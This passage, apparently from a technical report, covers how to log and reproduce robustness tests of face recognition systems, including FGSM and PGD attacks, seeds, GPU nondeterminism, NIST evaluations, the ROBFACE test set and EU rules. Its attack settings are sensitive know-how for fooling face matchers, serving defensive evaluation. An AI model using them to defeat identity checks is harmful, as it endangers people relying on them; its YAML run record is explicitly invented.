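Small technical details can greatly change the result of a robustness test. In the tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, for example, a half-pixel shift eliminated most of one attack's successes. The evaluator records such details in the run log so that others can check the result.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A test is repeatable if the same team gets the same result with the same setup. It is reproducible if a different team gets that result with the same setup. In a replication, a team runs the test on new data, such as photographs of different people. Some fields use these words differently, so a report should define them.

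A team that repeats its own test still has its files, so it mainly needs the settings, seeds and software versions. A second team repeating the test also needs everything the first team took for granted, including the exact photographs, pairs and model weights. A replication uses new photographs, so the new team needs the rules the first team used to choose people, form pairs and set the threshold.

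The log should therefore record both the threshold and the rule used to choose it. A team reproducing Mahmoudifar's thesis would use his threshold of 0.2268. If the team wanted to replicate the thesis on new people's faces, it would choose the threshold that gives equal rates of false matches and false non-matches on its own validation pairs, and would probably get a different number.

Repeating a test shows that the result was not an accident of one run, but any bug in the code will affect every run. This is also true when a second team runs the same code, although that team may discover steps that the first team forgot to write down. Only a replication tests whether the finding holds for other people and photographs.

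### The run log, field by field

The log should give the dataset's version and a hash of every file, because curators remove images, correct labels and release new versions under the same name. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common type, produces 64 hexadecimal digits whatever the file's size. A text file can list every image with its hash, and the hash of that list identifies the whole dataset. For Mahmoudifar's 169,396 images, the list would be about 17 megabytes.

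Two teams with identical files can still get different pixels, because JPEG decoders don't all round the same way. Hashing the aligned crops as well as the photographs helps to locate such differences. If the hashes of the photographs match but those of the crops don't, the difference arose during decoding, detection, alignment or resizing.

The pair list should be a file that lists, for each pair, the names of both images, the label and which image the evaluator altered. A description such as "3,000 random impostor pairs" is not enough, since another random draw would include different look-alikes.

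The model's name is also too vague to identify the network. In *RobFR*, two networks with the same architecture and loss formula were not equally easy to attack. A hash of the weights file shows which network the evaluator tested. The log should also include a hash of the detector, its settings and the rule for choosing a face when the photograph contains several. For the crop, it should give the alignment and resizing methods, the size, the pixel scale and the order of the colour channels. Some image software loads blue first and some loads red first, and a network that receives the channels in the wrong order will usually still produce a score, but a worse one.

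For ordinary degradation, the evaluator records the version of the perturbation code and the actual parameters, in the order the code applied them. "Gaussian noise, level 3" is ambiguous because some code, such as YAMLE, uses milder settings for very small images.

An attack has more settings to record:

- the loss, including its sign for genuine and impostor pairs
- ε with its unit
- the step size and the number of steps
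- the number of starts, and whether each begins at the clean crop or a random point
- the stopping rule
- which crop the attack returns, and whether the code rounds it to whole grey levels

The attack's stopping rule affects how others can use the results. If the attack stops as soon as a decision flips, most scores end just past the threshold, and the average change in score understates how far the attack could have moved the scores.

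Random seeds determine the noise patterns and starting points, and often the choice of pairs. Each pair should have its own seed. If the whole run uses one sequence of random numbers, skipping one refused pair gives every later pair different noise.

The log also needs the versions of the code, libraries and graphics driver, and the model of the graphics card. Automatic tools can collect much of this, but not all. A run logger from JuliaAI for the Julia programming language records the saved version of the user's code and whether there were unsaved changes. It doesn't record the changes themselves, the operating system or the datasets.

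Finally, the log should record the score and decision for every pair, with a reason for each refusal. Other researchers can then recalculate the error rates at a different threshold, resample by person or compare two conditions pair by pair. These records might also have explained why AdaFace's two sets of averages in *OODFace* disagree. The log should also include failed and abandoned runs, because otherwise an evaluator could run a test several times and report only the most convenient result.

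A general documentation standard may not cover all these fields. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard on documenting AI datasets and models, leaves out the documentation of whole systems. In face recognition, the detector, alignment and threshold are parts of the system outside the embedding network.

### An example record

The record below is illustrative. It describes an invented PGD test on 2,000 pairs, with shortened hashes.

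```yaml
# ILLUSTRATIVE: the dataset, hashes and results are invented
run:
  id: pgd-4-levels-run-2
  status: completed
  earlier_runs: run-1 stopped at pair 212, out of memory
  code: version 5e1f0c7, no unsaved changes
data:
  dataset: GateFaces 2.1, file list sha256 9b41...e07c
  pair_list: test_pairs_v3.csv, sha256 77d0...12ab
  pair_counts: 1000 genuine, 1000 impostor
  altered_image: first image of each pair
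system:
  detector: MTCNN, weights sha256 c3a8...5f19
  several_faces: use the largest
  alignment: rotate and scale to five landmarks
  crop: 160 x 160 pixels, bilinear resizing, red-green-blue
  rounding: clean crop rounded to whole grey levels
  pixel_scale: -1 to 1, computed as value / 127.5 - 1
  network: weights sha256 40be...d6c2
  score: cosine similarity
threshold:
  value: 0.31240
  rule: lowest value with FMR of at most 0.1%
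  origin: 200000 impostor pairs in val_pairs_v3.csv
degradation: none
attack:
  method: PGD on the aligned crop
  loss: minus the score if genuine, plus the score if impostor
  epsilon: 4 grey levels (0.03137 on the -1 to 1 scale)
  step_size: 0.5 grey levels
  steps: 100
  starts: 10 (1 from the clean crop, 9 random)
  stopping_rule: none, every step runs
  returned_crop: best at any step, after rounding to whole levels
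seeds:
  random_starts: 1000 x pair number + start number
  generator: NumPy PCG64, on the CPU
environment:
  software: Python 3.12.4, PyTorch 2.6.0, CUDA 12.4, cuDNN 9.1.0
  graphics: NVIDIA L4, driver 550.54
  deterministic_algorithms: on
  cudnn_benchmark: off
results:
  no_face_found: 6 genuine pairs, 5 impostor pairs
  clean_errors: 29 of 994 genuine, 1 of 995 impostor
  attacked_errors: 402 of 994 genuine, 151 of 995 impostor
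  scores: scores.csv, sha256 e652...90ad
  crops: 1989 PNG files, file list sha256 18fc...b374
```

The score file has one row for each pair. Its first three rows might be:

| Pair | Kind | Clean score | Clean decision | Attacked score | Attacked decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genuine | 0.58213 | Match | 0.27140 | Non-match |
| 2 | Impostor | 0.04417 | Non-match | 0.21902 | Non-match |
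| 3 | Genuine | None | No face in second image | None | Not attacked |

The counts let a reader check the arithmetic. If the 29 genuine pairs that failed when clean also failed under attack, the attack caused 373 of the other 965 to fail, a success rate of 38.7%. The reader can use the score file to check whether those 29 pairs did fail under attack.

### Why seeds are not enough

Using the same random seed makes a program draw the same random numbers each time, but the rest of the calculation can still vary. Mahmoudifar used PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical results aren't guaranteed across releases or platforms. Results may also differ between a processor and a graphics card, even with the same seeds.

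Rounding is one reason the last digits of a gradient can change from run to run. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A graphics card splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish, so the rounded total can vary.

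FGSM can turn a tiny change in the gradient into a much larger change in the image, because it uses only the gradient's sign. If the gradient for one colour value is 0.000000002 in one run and −0.000000001 in the next, the first run raises the value by ε and the second lowers it by ε. The two images differ by 2ε at that point, which is 16 grey levels if ε is 8.

Such reversals should be rare. If the gradients follow a normal distribution around zero and two runs differ by about one part in 10,000 of a typical gradient, the gradient will change sign for two or three of the 76,800 values in a 160 × 160 crop. Those gradients are close to zero, so the effect on the score will be too small to notice, but the files will have completely different hashes.

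PGD can amplify the difference because its second step starts from two slightly different crops, where the gradients may differ more. After 100 steps, the two runs may have produced different patterns, although the budget still limits the difference in any value to 2ε.

PyTorch can remove some of this variation. When benchmarking is on in the cuDNN library, the library times several ways of calculating a convolution and picks the fastest, which may differ between runs. Turning benchmarking off makes the choice consistent, but the chosen method may still give varying results. A separate setting makes PyTorch use deterministic methods where they exist and stop with an error where it knows that none does. The error identifies an operation that the evaluator must replace or mention in the log. With the warning-only option, some operations issue a warning and run the nondeterministic method anyway.

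A clean baseline may repeat exactly when a gradient attack doesn't, so an evaluator who checks only clean scores can easily miss the problem. For three of the four attention methods that PyTorch lists, the output calculation is deterministic but the gradient calculation is not, at least by default. Attention is a standard component of transformer networks, but convolutional networks can have a similar problem. The forum post *Clarification for reproducibility and determinism* quotes older PyTorch documentation on pooling, padding and sampling operations whose gradient calculations add numbers in a varying order.

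PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy have separate random number generators, and each one that the test uses needs a seed. The parallel processes that load images also need seeds. The simplest precaution for noise and random starts is to generate them once, save them and load the same file in every run.

### Three levels of agreement

Since a second run may differ slightly, the evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as the same result. Three levels of agreement are useful.

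The strictest standard is identical files, which the teams can check by comparing hashes. This is reasonable for the photographs, pair list and weights, and also for clean crops and JPEG-compressed images if both teams use the same software versions. It is often too strict for attacked crops, because one reversed gradient sign changes the hash.

The next level is matching scores within a tolerance. Single-precision numbers, the usual kind in neural networks, are accurate to six or seven digits, as a user notes in the PyTorch forum thread *Precision / Determinism / Reproducibility Issues*, and errors build up through a network's layers. A difference of 0.0001 in a clean score is therefore not a concern, but one of 0.05 suggests a different crop or different weights. For attacked scores, the evaluator can measure natural variation by running the same attack five times, preferably on two kinds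 of graphics card, and use the largest difference as the tolerance.

The tolerance also shows how many decisions can change by chance. If it is 0.001 and three of 400 attacked pairs score within 0.001 of the threshold, a second team's count of flipped decisions should differ from the first team's by at most three.

The loosest level requires only that error rates agree within their confidence intervals. This suits replications with new samples of people, because the intervals describe the variation between samples, but it is too lenient when both teams use the same pairs. For example, Mahmoudifar's PGD attack flipped 264 of 400 decisions at ε = 0.010. If a second team flips 252 with 400 new pairs, the difference of three percentage points means little, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 6.6 points. If the team flips 252 with the same 400 pairs and only three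 were close to the threshold, at least nine changed decisions need an explanation.

### Storing the altered images or making them again

An evaluator can store every altered image or the instructions for making it. Altered crops take little storage. Mahmoudifar's two attacks at five budgets produced 4,000 crops, which would take about 307 megabytes at one byte per colour value. Stored images let a second team check that no pixel's change exceeds the budget, or test the same crops on another network. The team still needs the attack code, because a crop that failed to fool the system doesn't show how thoroughly the attack searched for a better one.

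Attacked crops should be saved in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression removes part of the attack. If the evaluator rounds each crop to whole grey levels before scoring it, the PNG file holds exactly what the network received.

If the network received fractional values, the evaluator needs to save each crop as an array of single-precision numbers. At four bytes per colour value, the 4,000 crops take about 1.2 gigabytes. Half precision would halve this, but on the −1 to 1 scale it can change a bright pixel by up to 0.00024, which is 12% of Mahmoudifar's smallest budget.

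FGSM allows a much smaller record. Every colour value moves up or down by ε, so one bit per value is enough, apart from the rare values whose gradient is exactly zero. The pattern for a 160 × 160 crop takes 9.6 kilobytes and works for all five budgets, because FGSM calculates its signs only once. Anyone with the clean crop and this pattern can rebuild the attacked versions exactly.

For ordinary degradation of full photographs, it is usually better to regenerate the images than to store them. Suppose a test has 12,000 photographs of 12 megapixels each, with five levels each of noise, compression and lighting. With five seeds for each noise level, there are 35 versions of each photograph, which would take about 15 terabytes in total without compression. The evaluator can instead store the code, the parameters, the seeds and a hash of each result, plus about 100 complete images. If the hashes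 don't match later, the evaluator can use those images to check whether the difference is one grey level or a different operation. In compression tests, the JPEG files are small enough to keep, as long as nobody re-saves them.

### What a second team would have to guess

Mahmoudifar lists a reproducible pipeline among the contributions of his thesis. The table compares the details in the thesis with the fields above.

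| Field | What the thesis gives | What a second team would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 500 people and 169,396 images from VGGFace2 | Which people, and whether the files are the same |
| Pairs | 3,800 test pairs from 76 people, of which 3,789 were usable | Which people and pairs, and which 11 pairs dropped out |
| Attacked pairs | 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs, all correct when clean | How he chose them from about 3,475 correct pairs |
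| Face crop | MTCNN on the CPU, 160 × 160 pixels, margin of 14 pixels | The resizing method, whether the software rotated the face, and which face it used if there were several |
| Network | InceptionResnetV1 from the facenet-pytorch library, trained on VGGFace2 | The library version and the hash of the weights |
| Threshold | 0.2268, at equal error on the validation pairs | Nothing important |
| Attacks | Pixel scale, five values of ε, seven PGD steps of ε/7 | The exact loss, any random start, any early stopping, and any rounding |
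| Filters | JPEG quality 50, blur radius 1.0, 3 × 3 median, 4-bit colour | The image software and the rounding rule for 4-bit colour |
| Environment | Operating system, Python 3.10.20, PyTorch 2.4.1, CUDA 12.1, RTX 4090 Laptop GPU | The cuDNN and driver versions, and the settings for deterministic calculation |
| Seeds | None | All of them |
| Results | Totals and averages | The score and decision for each pair |

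Mahmoudifar describes the computing environment in more detail than the choice of pairs. He reports that a test multiplication of two matrices took about 0.0198 seconds, which affects none of the results, but he gives no random seed. The environment table also mistakenly lists the operating system as Windows 10, build 26100, a build number that belongs to Windows 11. Because the table includes the exact build number, a reader can correct the name.

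The source of the photographs is less clear than it appears in the table. He describes the data as a subset of VGGFace2 in the methods chapter, but as "a local corpus rather than a formally documented public benchmark release" in the chapter on limitations. Both descriptions could be true if he stored a subset on his own computer and never documented which images it held. A second team could compare his total of 169,396 images with the size of VGGFace2's official test set. If the numbers match, the two sets are very likely the same.

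A team repeating a test has to guess any setting the paper leaves out, but some of these guesses hardly affect the results. For example, Mahmoudifar doesn't write out the attack loss. The score itself and the distance between scaled embeddings lead to the same pixel changes, so a team that used either would probably get close to the original results.

The random start matters much more. If the attack starts from the clean crop, Mahmoudifar's seven steps are just enough to move a colour value to the edge of the budget. If it starts from a random point between −ε and ε, seven steps may be too few, and the average final change is only 75% of ε even if every step goes in the right direction. A team that added a random start, as most descriptions of PGD recommend, might then measure a weaker attack and wrongly conclude that the thesis had overstated the danger.

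The choice of the 400 pairs also affects the result. Mahmoudifar describes the selection as balanced between genuine and impostor pairs, but doesn't say how he chose the pairs. A random draw should represent the correct pairs fairly well, but a few people could dominate the sample if he took the first correct pairs in a list sorted by name.

The thesis explains the main design and gives the threshold rule, so a second team could use it to replicate the study. Without the pair list, the team could compare only overall error rates, not individual scores. Mahmoudifar states that his code is in a GitHub repository, which could fill many of these gaps, but the text of the thesis doesn't give its address.

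### When nobody can share the photographs

Some records are difficult to publish because they identify people. Under European Union law, a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and stricter rules apply when software processes it to establish who the person is. Removing names doesn't make a set of embeddings anonymous, because embeddings are used to recognise people. Even a list of hashes can reveal who took part, since anyone with a copy of a volunteer's photograph can calculate its hash and look for it in the list.

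An evaluator who can't release the photographs can still publish the code, the settings and the scores, with a random ID in place of each person's name. Other teams can then check the error rates and confidence intervals, but not the scores themselves. To check the scores, a second team can send its program to the evaluator, who runs it on the photographs and returns the results. The second team has to trust that the evaluator used the right files. The evaluator can give some protection by publishing a hash of the complete file list before the test, because any later change to the list would change the hash.

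Volunteers may also withdraw their consent. If the evaluator deletes a person's photographs, nobody can reproduce the original result exactly. The evaluator can still use the per-pair scores to recalculate the error rates without that person, and add the new figures to the log alongside the old ones. If the law or the consent form also requires deleting the person's scores, the evaluator needs to recalculate the error rates first.

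Whole datasets also disappear. In 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, the source of the MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 training sets. Unofficial copies of withdrawn datasets often remain online, and a hash can show whether a copy is identical to the original. Even an identical copy may be unethical to use if it contains photographs of people who never agreed to take part. Repeating the test with new volunteers avoids this problem and provides better evidence than rerunning it on the old files.

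Keeping the test photographs secret prevents developers from tuning a system to them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for wrong labels, duplicate people or overlap with the training data. The published tests have had all three problems. The organisers can reduce this conflict by releasing a small sample for checking the code, letting an independent auditor inspect the rest and publishing the full set when they retire it, if the people in it have agreed. Alternatively, they can publish the photographs and keep only the random seeds secret, so that outsiders can check the labels but developers can't prepare for the exact noise patterns.

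### Dioptra

Software can do much of the record-keeping. NIST develops Dioptra, a free platform for running and tracking tests of AI models. The *Dioptra Overview* describes it as a way to manage the "combinatorial explosion" of possible tests. It would suit the test with 176 conditions in the previous section.

An evaluator first writes each operation, such as loading the pairs or running PGD, as a Python function. A workflow file connects the functions, and its parameters might include ε and the number of PGD steps. NIST's *Dioptra Components* calls one run of a workflow a job. A metric is a number, such as the false non-match rate, that belongs to one step of a job. An artifact is an output that the job saves to disk. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* gives saved adversarial images as an example, and a file of scores for every pair would be another.

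Dioptra automatically saves snapshots, which are dated versions of the experiment, code, workflow and artifacts. According to NIST's project description, *Dioptra*, the software keeps a full history of experiments and their inputs. If somebody edits the PGD function in March, the record of a February job should still point to the earlier version.

Dioptra can't supply information that the evaluator's code leaves out. A step size fixed in the code won't appear among the job's parameters, although the snapshot of the code preserves it. Jobs run in containers, which package a program with its libraries. A container fixes the library versions but not the host computer's graphics driver, so the evaluator should add a function that saves the driver version and hardware details as an artifact. If a gradient calculation varies between runs, Dioptra won't make it deterministic.

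Open-source development of Dioptra started in 2022. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*) that the software left its early test stage on 26 July 2024 and gained the ability to track all the elements of an experiment. Version 1.0 followed in January 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 19 February, according to the Python package index (PyPI, 2026). Dioptra runs only Python code. Its included workers for PyTorch and TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, run on the ordinary processor, and users with a graphics card can set up workers for it.

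Dioptra's main weakness for face tests is access control. It has user accounts, but NIST describes the access controls as "coming soon", and the only user group is "public", meaning the platform's users rather than everyone on the internet. A laboratory therefore can't yet rely on groups to hide one project's photographs from another project's staff. Until that changes, a team with sensitive photographs should run its own copy on a restricted server, or keep the images elsewhere and store only their hashes and scores in Dioptra.

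## Standards, official evaluations and reusable test suites

A complete run log lets a second laboratory repeat a test, but it doesn't help laboratories compare results from tests they designed separately. Standards, official evaluations and shared test sets help by fixing some of the design choices in advance, though each leaves many open.

### Two standards for neural networks

IEEE 3129-2023, a standard for image recognition services in general, comes closest to combining noise, compression and gradient attacks in one protocol. The public description from its publisher, IEEE (2023), lists test specifications and indicators for common corruption and adversarial attacks, and a framework for assessing a service under various settings. The description gives no severity levels, attack budgets or pass marks, and it doesn't mention faces. The OECD's catalogue entry, *IEEE 3129-2023*, adds that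 the standard "specifies robustness requirements", but the entry reproduces a 2022 summary that predates the standard's publication.

If a supplier says it followed IEEE 3129, the buyer still needs to know the types and strengths of corruption, the value of ε, the number of attack steps, the attacker's knowledge and the threshold. A face test also needs separate figures for false matches and false non-matches, whatever the general standard prescribes.

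ISO/IEC (2023) describes its standard 24029-2 as a method for selecting, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks, whereas IEEE 3129 concerns testing. An attack searches for one image that causes an error, while a formal method tries to show that no such image exists in a stated set (the domain). The standard's published contents list gives four properties to assess: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The first two matter most for a face matcher. Stability usually means that the decision stays the same everywhere in the domain, and sensitivity is how far the score can move within it.

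A bound on the gradient shows how such a proof can work. Let $g_i(x')$ be the gradient of the score for colour value i at a crop x′, and suppose that the sum of the absolute gradients never exceeds K at any crop within ε of the original. No change within the budget can then move the score by more than Kε, so the decision is certain to hold if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{|s - \tau|}{K}.$$

The toy crop attacked earlier scored 0.600 against a threshold of 0.58, and its gradients summed to 3.20 at the clean crop. If a formal method proves that the sum stays below 4.0 throughout the neighbourhood, no change smaller than 0.005 can cause a rejection. FGSM caused a rejection with a change of 0.010. Neither result shows whether a rejection is possible for budgets between 0.005 and 0.010, but a tighter bound or a stronger attack would narrow that range.

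K is hard to calculate for real networks. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, note that calculating the exact bound is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method is fast in general. Approximations often take minutes for a single image. Other formal tools tend to return "unknown" or can't handle networks as large as those used for face recognition. The theory also assumes that a distance describes the change to the image, which suits a limit on pixel changes but not a lamp that moves to one side of the face.

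In a face test, ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore mainly helps make claims precise. The evaluator still chooses the domain, the property and the tool. A proof covers both noise and attacks, but only within that domain.

### NIST's evaluations

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation leaves fewer decisions to the tester. Developers send NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on private photographs. NIST also chooses the pairs of photographs, the computer and the false match rate at which it compares algorithms. The developer controls everything inside the software, including face detection and alignment.

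The difficulty in these tests comes from real cameras and real travellers. The table shows the lowest false non-match rates that Biometric Update reports from the October and November updates of the one-to-one evaluation.

| Images compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Developers with that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | Innovatrics, Paravision, QazSmartVision.AI, TrueSight |
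| Visa photograph and border picture | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | QazSmartVision.AI, TrueSight |
| Two border pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | QazSmartVision.AI, STCON, TrueSight |
| Kiosk picture and border picture | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% | SenseTime |

The mugshot row isn't directly comparable with the others, because NIST allowed ten times as many false matches there. Results differ much more between visa and kiosk pictures than between suppliers. The kiosk results Biometric Update gives for nine developers range only from 3.72% to 4.19%. An operator choosing among these suppliers would probably gain more by improving the kiosk's camera position and lighting than by switching suppliers.

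The smallest gaps in the rankings may be due to chance. Twelve developers had an FNMR of 0.21% on mugshots, 0.01 percentage points behind the leaders. If two algorithms were tested on separate sets of independent genuine pairs, each set would need about 1.6 million pairs for a gap of that size to be significant at the usual 5% level. NIST tests every algorithm on the same photographs, which reduces the number needed, but it publishes the ranking without confidence intervals.

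Holding the false match rate fixed is also different from holding the threshold fixed, so an operator who sets the threshold on visa photographs and then uses it at a kiosk could see error rates that are not in the table.

Some of NIST's categories isolate one factor better than the kiosk does. One compares mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, and another uses visa photographs with the head turned 45 degrees or more. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in an earlier round, an algorithm from the company ROC came fourth on mugshots and fourteenth on turned heads. Even these categories have no severity levels, so they can't show when an algorithm begins to fail as the light gets worse.

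From 30 November 2026, a developer new to NIST's one-to-many evaluation must first submit a one-to-one algorithm with an FNMR of at most 2.5% at an FMR of one in a million, measured on the visa and border images. According to Biometric Update, about seven in ten of the algorithms with a published result already meet this limit. It is about 18 times the best current rate, so it excludes weak algorithms without requiring excellent ones. The limit isn't a robustness requirement, and every algorithm with a kiosk result reported above would miss it if NIST applied it to kiosk pictures.

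On the same date, NIST will add photographs to the one-to-many evaluation. They will come from a wider range of cameras, with more variation in quality and longer gaps between pictures. NIST hasn't yet said how many it will add. Algorithms in both evaluations will have to produce a template, NIST's term for the stored embedding, in under two seconds per image on one core of a specified processor.

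None of these categories involves FGSM or PGD, and no other NIST face track appears to test them. NIST does evaluate software that detects presentation attacks and morphs, which are blends of two people's faces, but those evaluations test the detector. Developers submit compiled software that returns templates and scores but no gradients, which also rules out an ordinary white-box attack. NIST could still run transfer or query-based attacks. At the two-second limit, the 10,000 queries that Kaznacheev and colleagues used would take about five and a half hours on one core, which is feasible for a small sample of faces but not for millions of pairs.

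### Why camera checks don't measure the network

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is an international standard for testing whether a system detects presentation attacks, such as a mask in front of the lens. CEN/TS 18099 is a European technical specification for testing whether a system detects injection attacks.

Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a recent test by the testing company BixeLab under ISO/IEC 30107-3. The laboratory presented 100 attacks of four types to one product and made 40 genuine attempts with eight volunteers. Its published conclusion, that it tested the product in compliance with the standard, describes the method and does not give an error rate.

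Even a perfect result leaves uncertainty because the samples are small. With 25 independent attempts for each type of attack and no successes, the true success rate for one type could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. With no wrong rejections in 40 genuine attempts, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The eight volunteers each made several attempts, so the real uncertainty is greater.

BixeLab's injection test used virtual cameras, emulated phones and other methods to replace the camera's image with deepfakes, morphs and animated faces. The laboratory observed no successful bypass within the scope of the test. It described its work as closely aligned with CEN/TS 18099, because the US body that accredits such laboratories doesn't yet accredit them for this specification.

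Neither kind of test measures how far a small change to the pixels moves the similarity score. Suppose an injection check stops 99 of every 100 altered files, and a PGD pattern flips the decision for 66% of the files that get through. If the two are independent, an attempt succeeds 0.66% of the time. If the check stops only half of the files, the success rate rises to 33%, even though the embedding network is no more fragile than before.

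That protection can be valuable, but it doesn't cover uploaded photographs. An insider may be able to place a file directly in the database, and a software update can weaken the check without changing the network. An operator therefore needs the results of both tests.

BixeLab also carried out an ordinary accuracy test at Brisbane Airport for the company Cognitec, comparing kiosk pictures with passport images and searching bag-drop pictures against a gallery of 7,712 references. The test followed two parts of ISO/IEC 19795, the series that includes the general standard on error rates. An on-site test like this covers the lighting and camera angles that travellers encounter, but not deliberate attacks or conditions that didn't occur during the test.

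### ROBFACE: attacks made in advance

Running PGD on every new version of a model takes time and requires the model's gradients. Zhang and Sun's alternative, ROBFACE, is a fixed set of altered face images that a tester runs through the system like any other test set. The first version, RobFace-01, covers eight kinds of change: pixel changes under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, glasses, face masks, lighting, radial distortion, age and pose. It includes both designed attacks and changes with ordinary causes, though Zhang and Sun search for harmful settings for both.

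The test set is built in three stages. First, a kind of change and its limit are chosen, for example glasses that cover at most 5% of the image. Then 6,000 image pairs are taken from three public test sets, and a search looks for harmful versions of one image in each pair, using the gradients of a single network trained with the ArcFace method. The search runs for 100 steps and keeps an image only if it does more damage than every earlier version. The resulting pool ranges from nearly harmless to very harmful images.

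In the last step, a genetic algorithm, which improves a selection by repeatedly combining and altering the best ones so far, picks 1,251 to 3,360 images for each kind of change. The glasses set has 2,334. The algorithm looks for images whose results agree with PGD tests on five models, by minimising

$$\text{corr}(E_z, R) + \lambda_1\left[\text{mean}(E_z) - \lambda_2\,\text{sd}(E_z)\right].$$

Here z is the selection, $E_z$ lists the number of errors each model makes on the selected images, and R lists the models' accuracies under PGD. The ideal correlation is −1, because the most robust model should make the fewest errors. The standard deviation, sd, favours images that separate the models clearly. Zhang and Sun intend the mean to favour images that fool many models, but minimising the mean number of errors does the opposite. The mean's sign is probably a misprint, and checking their published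 code should confirm whether it is.

The system judges each pair in the finished set once, and its robustness score is the share of correct decisions. The method requires no gradients, so it also works for a commercial service.

Zhang and Sun describe ROBFACE as more than 200 times faster than existing methods, but the average times in their results add up to about six minutes for all nine models, compared with 14.4 hours for PGD, or 143 times faster. For individual models, the ratio ranges from 50 to 426. Building a new set takes nearly ten hours for each kind of change, in addition to the PGD tests on the five models, so the method saves time overall only if testers reuse the set for many systems or versions.

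### Can stored images replace a new attack?

Across nine models, the ROBFACE scores correlate well with accuracy under PGD. The correlation is 0.90 for glasses, 0.92 for the ℓ∞ limit, 0.97 for the ℓ2 limit and radial distortion, and 0.99 for the other four. The nine include the five models that the researchers used to select the images, so the correlations partly reflect how well the images fit those five.

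The best test of the selection is how well it works for the models left out of it. Zhang and Sun report an average correlation of 0.95 for these models. They write that three models remained, but selecting with five of the nine leaves four. With four models and normally distributed scores, unrelated results would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, 5% of the time. With three models, this would happen 20% of the time. Good results for all eight kinds of change make a coincidence less likely, but they all come from the same few models.

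Zhang and Sun prefer the correlation across all nine models, because a small group can be in the right order internally and still be out of line with the rest. But their own experiment shows that this overall figure can suggest moderate agreement even when the test set ranks unfamiliar models almost backwards. When they selected the glasses images by correlation alone, without the mean and standard deviation terms, the overall correlation was 0.54, but it was 1.00 for the five models used in the selection and −0.83 for the other four.

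Highly correlated scores can still differ. If three models have accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% under PGD and score 50%, 60% and 70% on the stored images, the correlation is 1. A reader who took the stored-image score as the accuracy under attack would overestimate it by 40 percentage points. Zhang and Sun acknowledge a similar gap between the two sets of results in the lighting test, although the ranking was right.

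Agreement with formal methods is weaker. The comparison uses CLEVER, which estimates the gradient bound from sampled points, so it doesn't provide a proof. CLEVER applies only to the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, for which the paper reports correlations of 0.48 and 0.63. It is unclear from the wording whether CLEVER is being compared with ROBFACE or with PGD. On their project page, Zhang and Sun claim strong correlation with both PGD and formal methods for all kinds of change, which goes beyond the evidence in the paper.

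The larger problem is that the pixel patterns are transfer attacks on every model except the one that supplied the gradients, and the *FACESEC* results showed that a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. The nine models in the ROBFACE study also have no defences, so the correlations may not hold for a network behind a JPEG filter, because the filter could damage the stored patterns.

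A fixed test set is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A developer could reasonably run it after each update, treating a sudden drop in the score as an early warning, and run a full white-box attack before release.

Developers can also train on a public set. Zhang and Sun demonstrated this with one network, which scored 0 on the glasses images before they trained it on RobFace-01 and 0.98 afterward. To counter this, they repeat the selection with a secret random seed, which produces a different set of images from the same pool. The network's score fell to 0.52 on such a set.

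The study attributes the remaining gain, from 0 to 0.52, to a real improvement, because training on attacked images is a known defence. That is plausible, but the network's familiarity with the image pairs could explain part of the gain. The stated selection rate of about 1.6% implies a pool of roughly 146,000 glasses images, or 24 for each original pair. If both selections were random, about a third of the images in the new set would come from pairs the network had already seen in training, with slightly different glasses. A new PGD attack on the retrained network would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

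The secret seed also hides only which images are chosen from the pool. A developer could rebuild the pool with the published code and train on all of it, and then any seed would select images the system had already seen. Secret photographs of new people, altered with the gradients of an undisclosed network, would offer better protection, but outsiders couldn't check them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates legal duties for high-risk systems, but most one-to-one verification falls outside that category. Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk where the law permits it, such as searching for the faces of passers-by in a police database. It expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so phone unlocking and simple passport gates are normally not high-risk under this entry. Another entry covers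 systems that identify people in migration and border control, except for checking travel documents.

Verification may still be high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. An example could be a medical device that uses face recognition to make sure it treats the right patient. The European Union clarified in its 2026 amendments that a component used only for convenience doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

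Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, so it includes problems caused by a dark corridor or a noisy camera. Cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, and the provider must take measures against them "where appropriate". The article doesn't set a severity level, value of ε or maximum error rate, or prescribe FGSM or PGD. However, a provider would find it hard to show resistance to adversarial examples without some test of this kind.

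The 2026 amendments link the EU's AI Act to its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components. A high-risk system that falls under both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. That rule doesn't apply to accuracy or robustness, so the provider still needs evidence of how the system handles ordinary image degradation.

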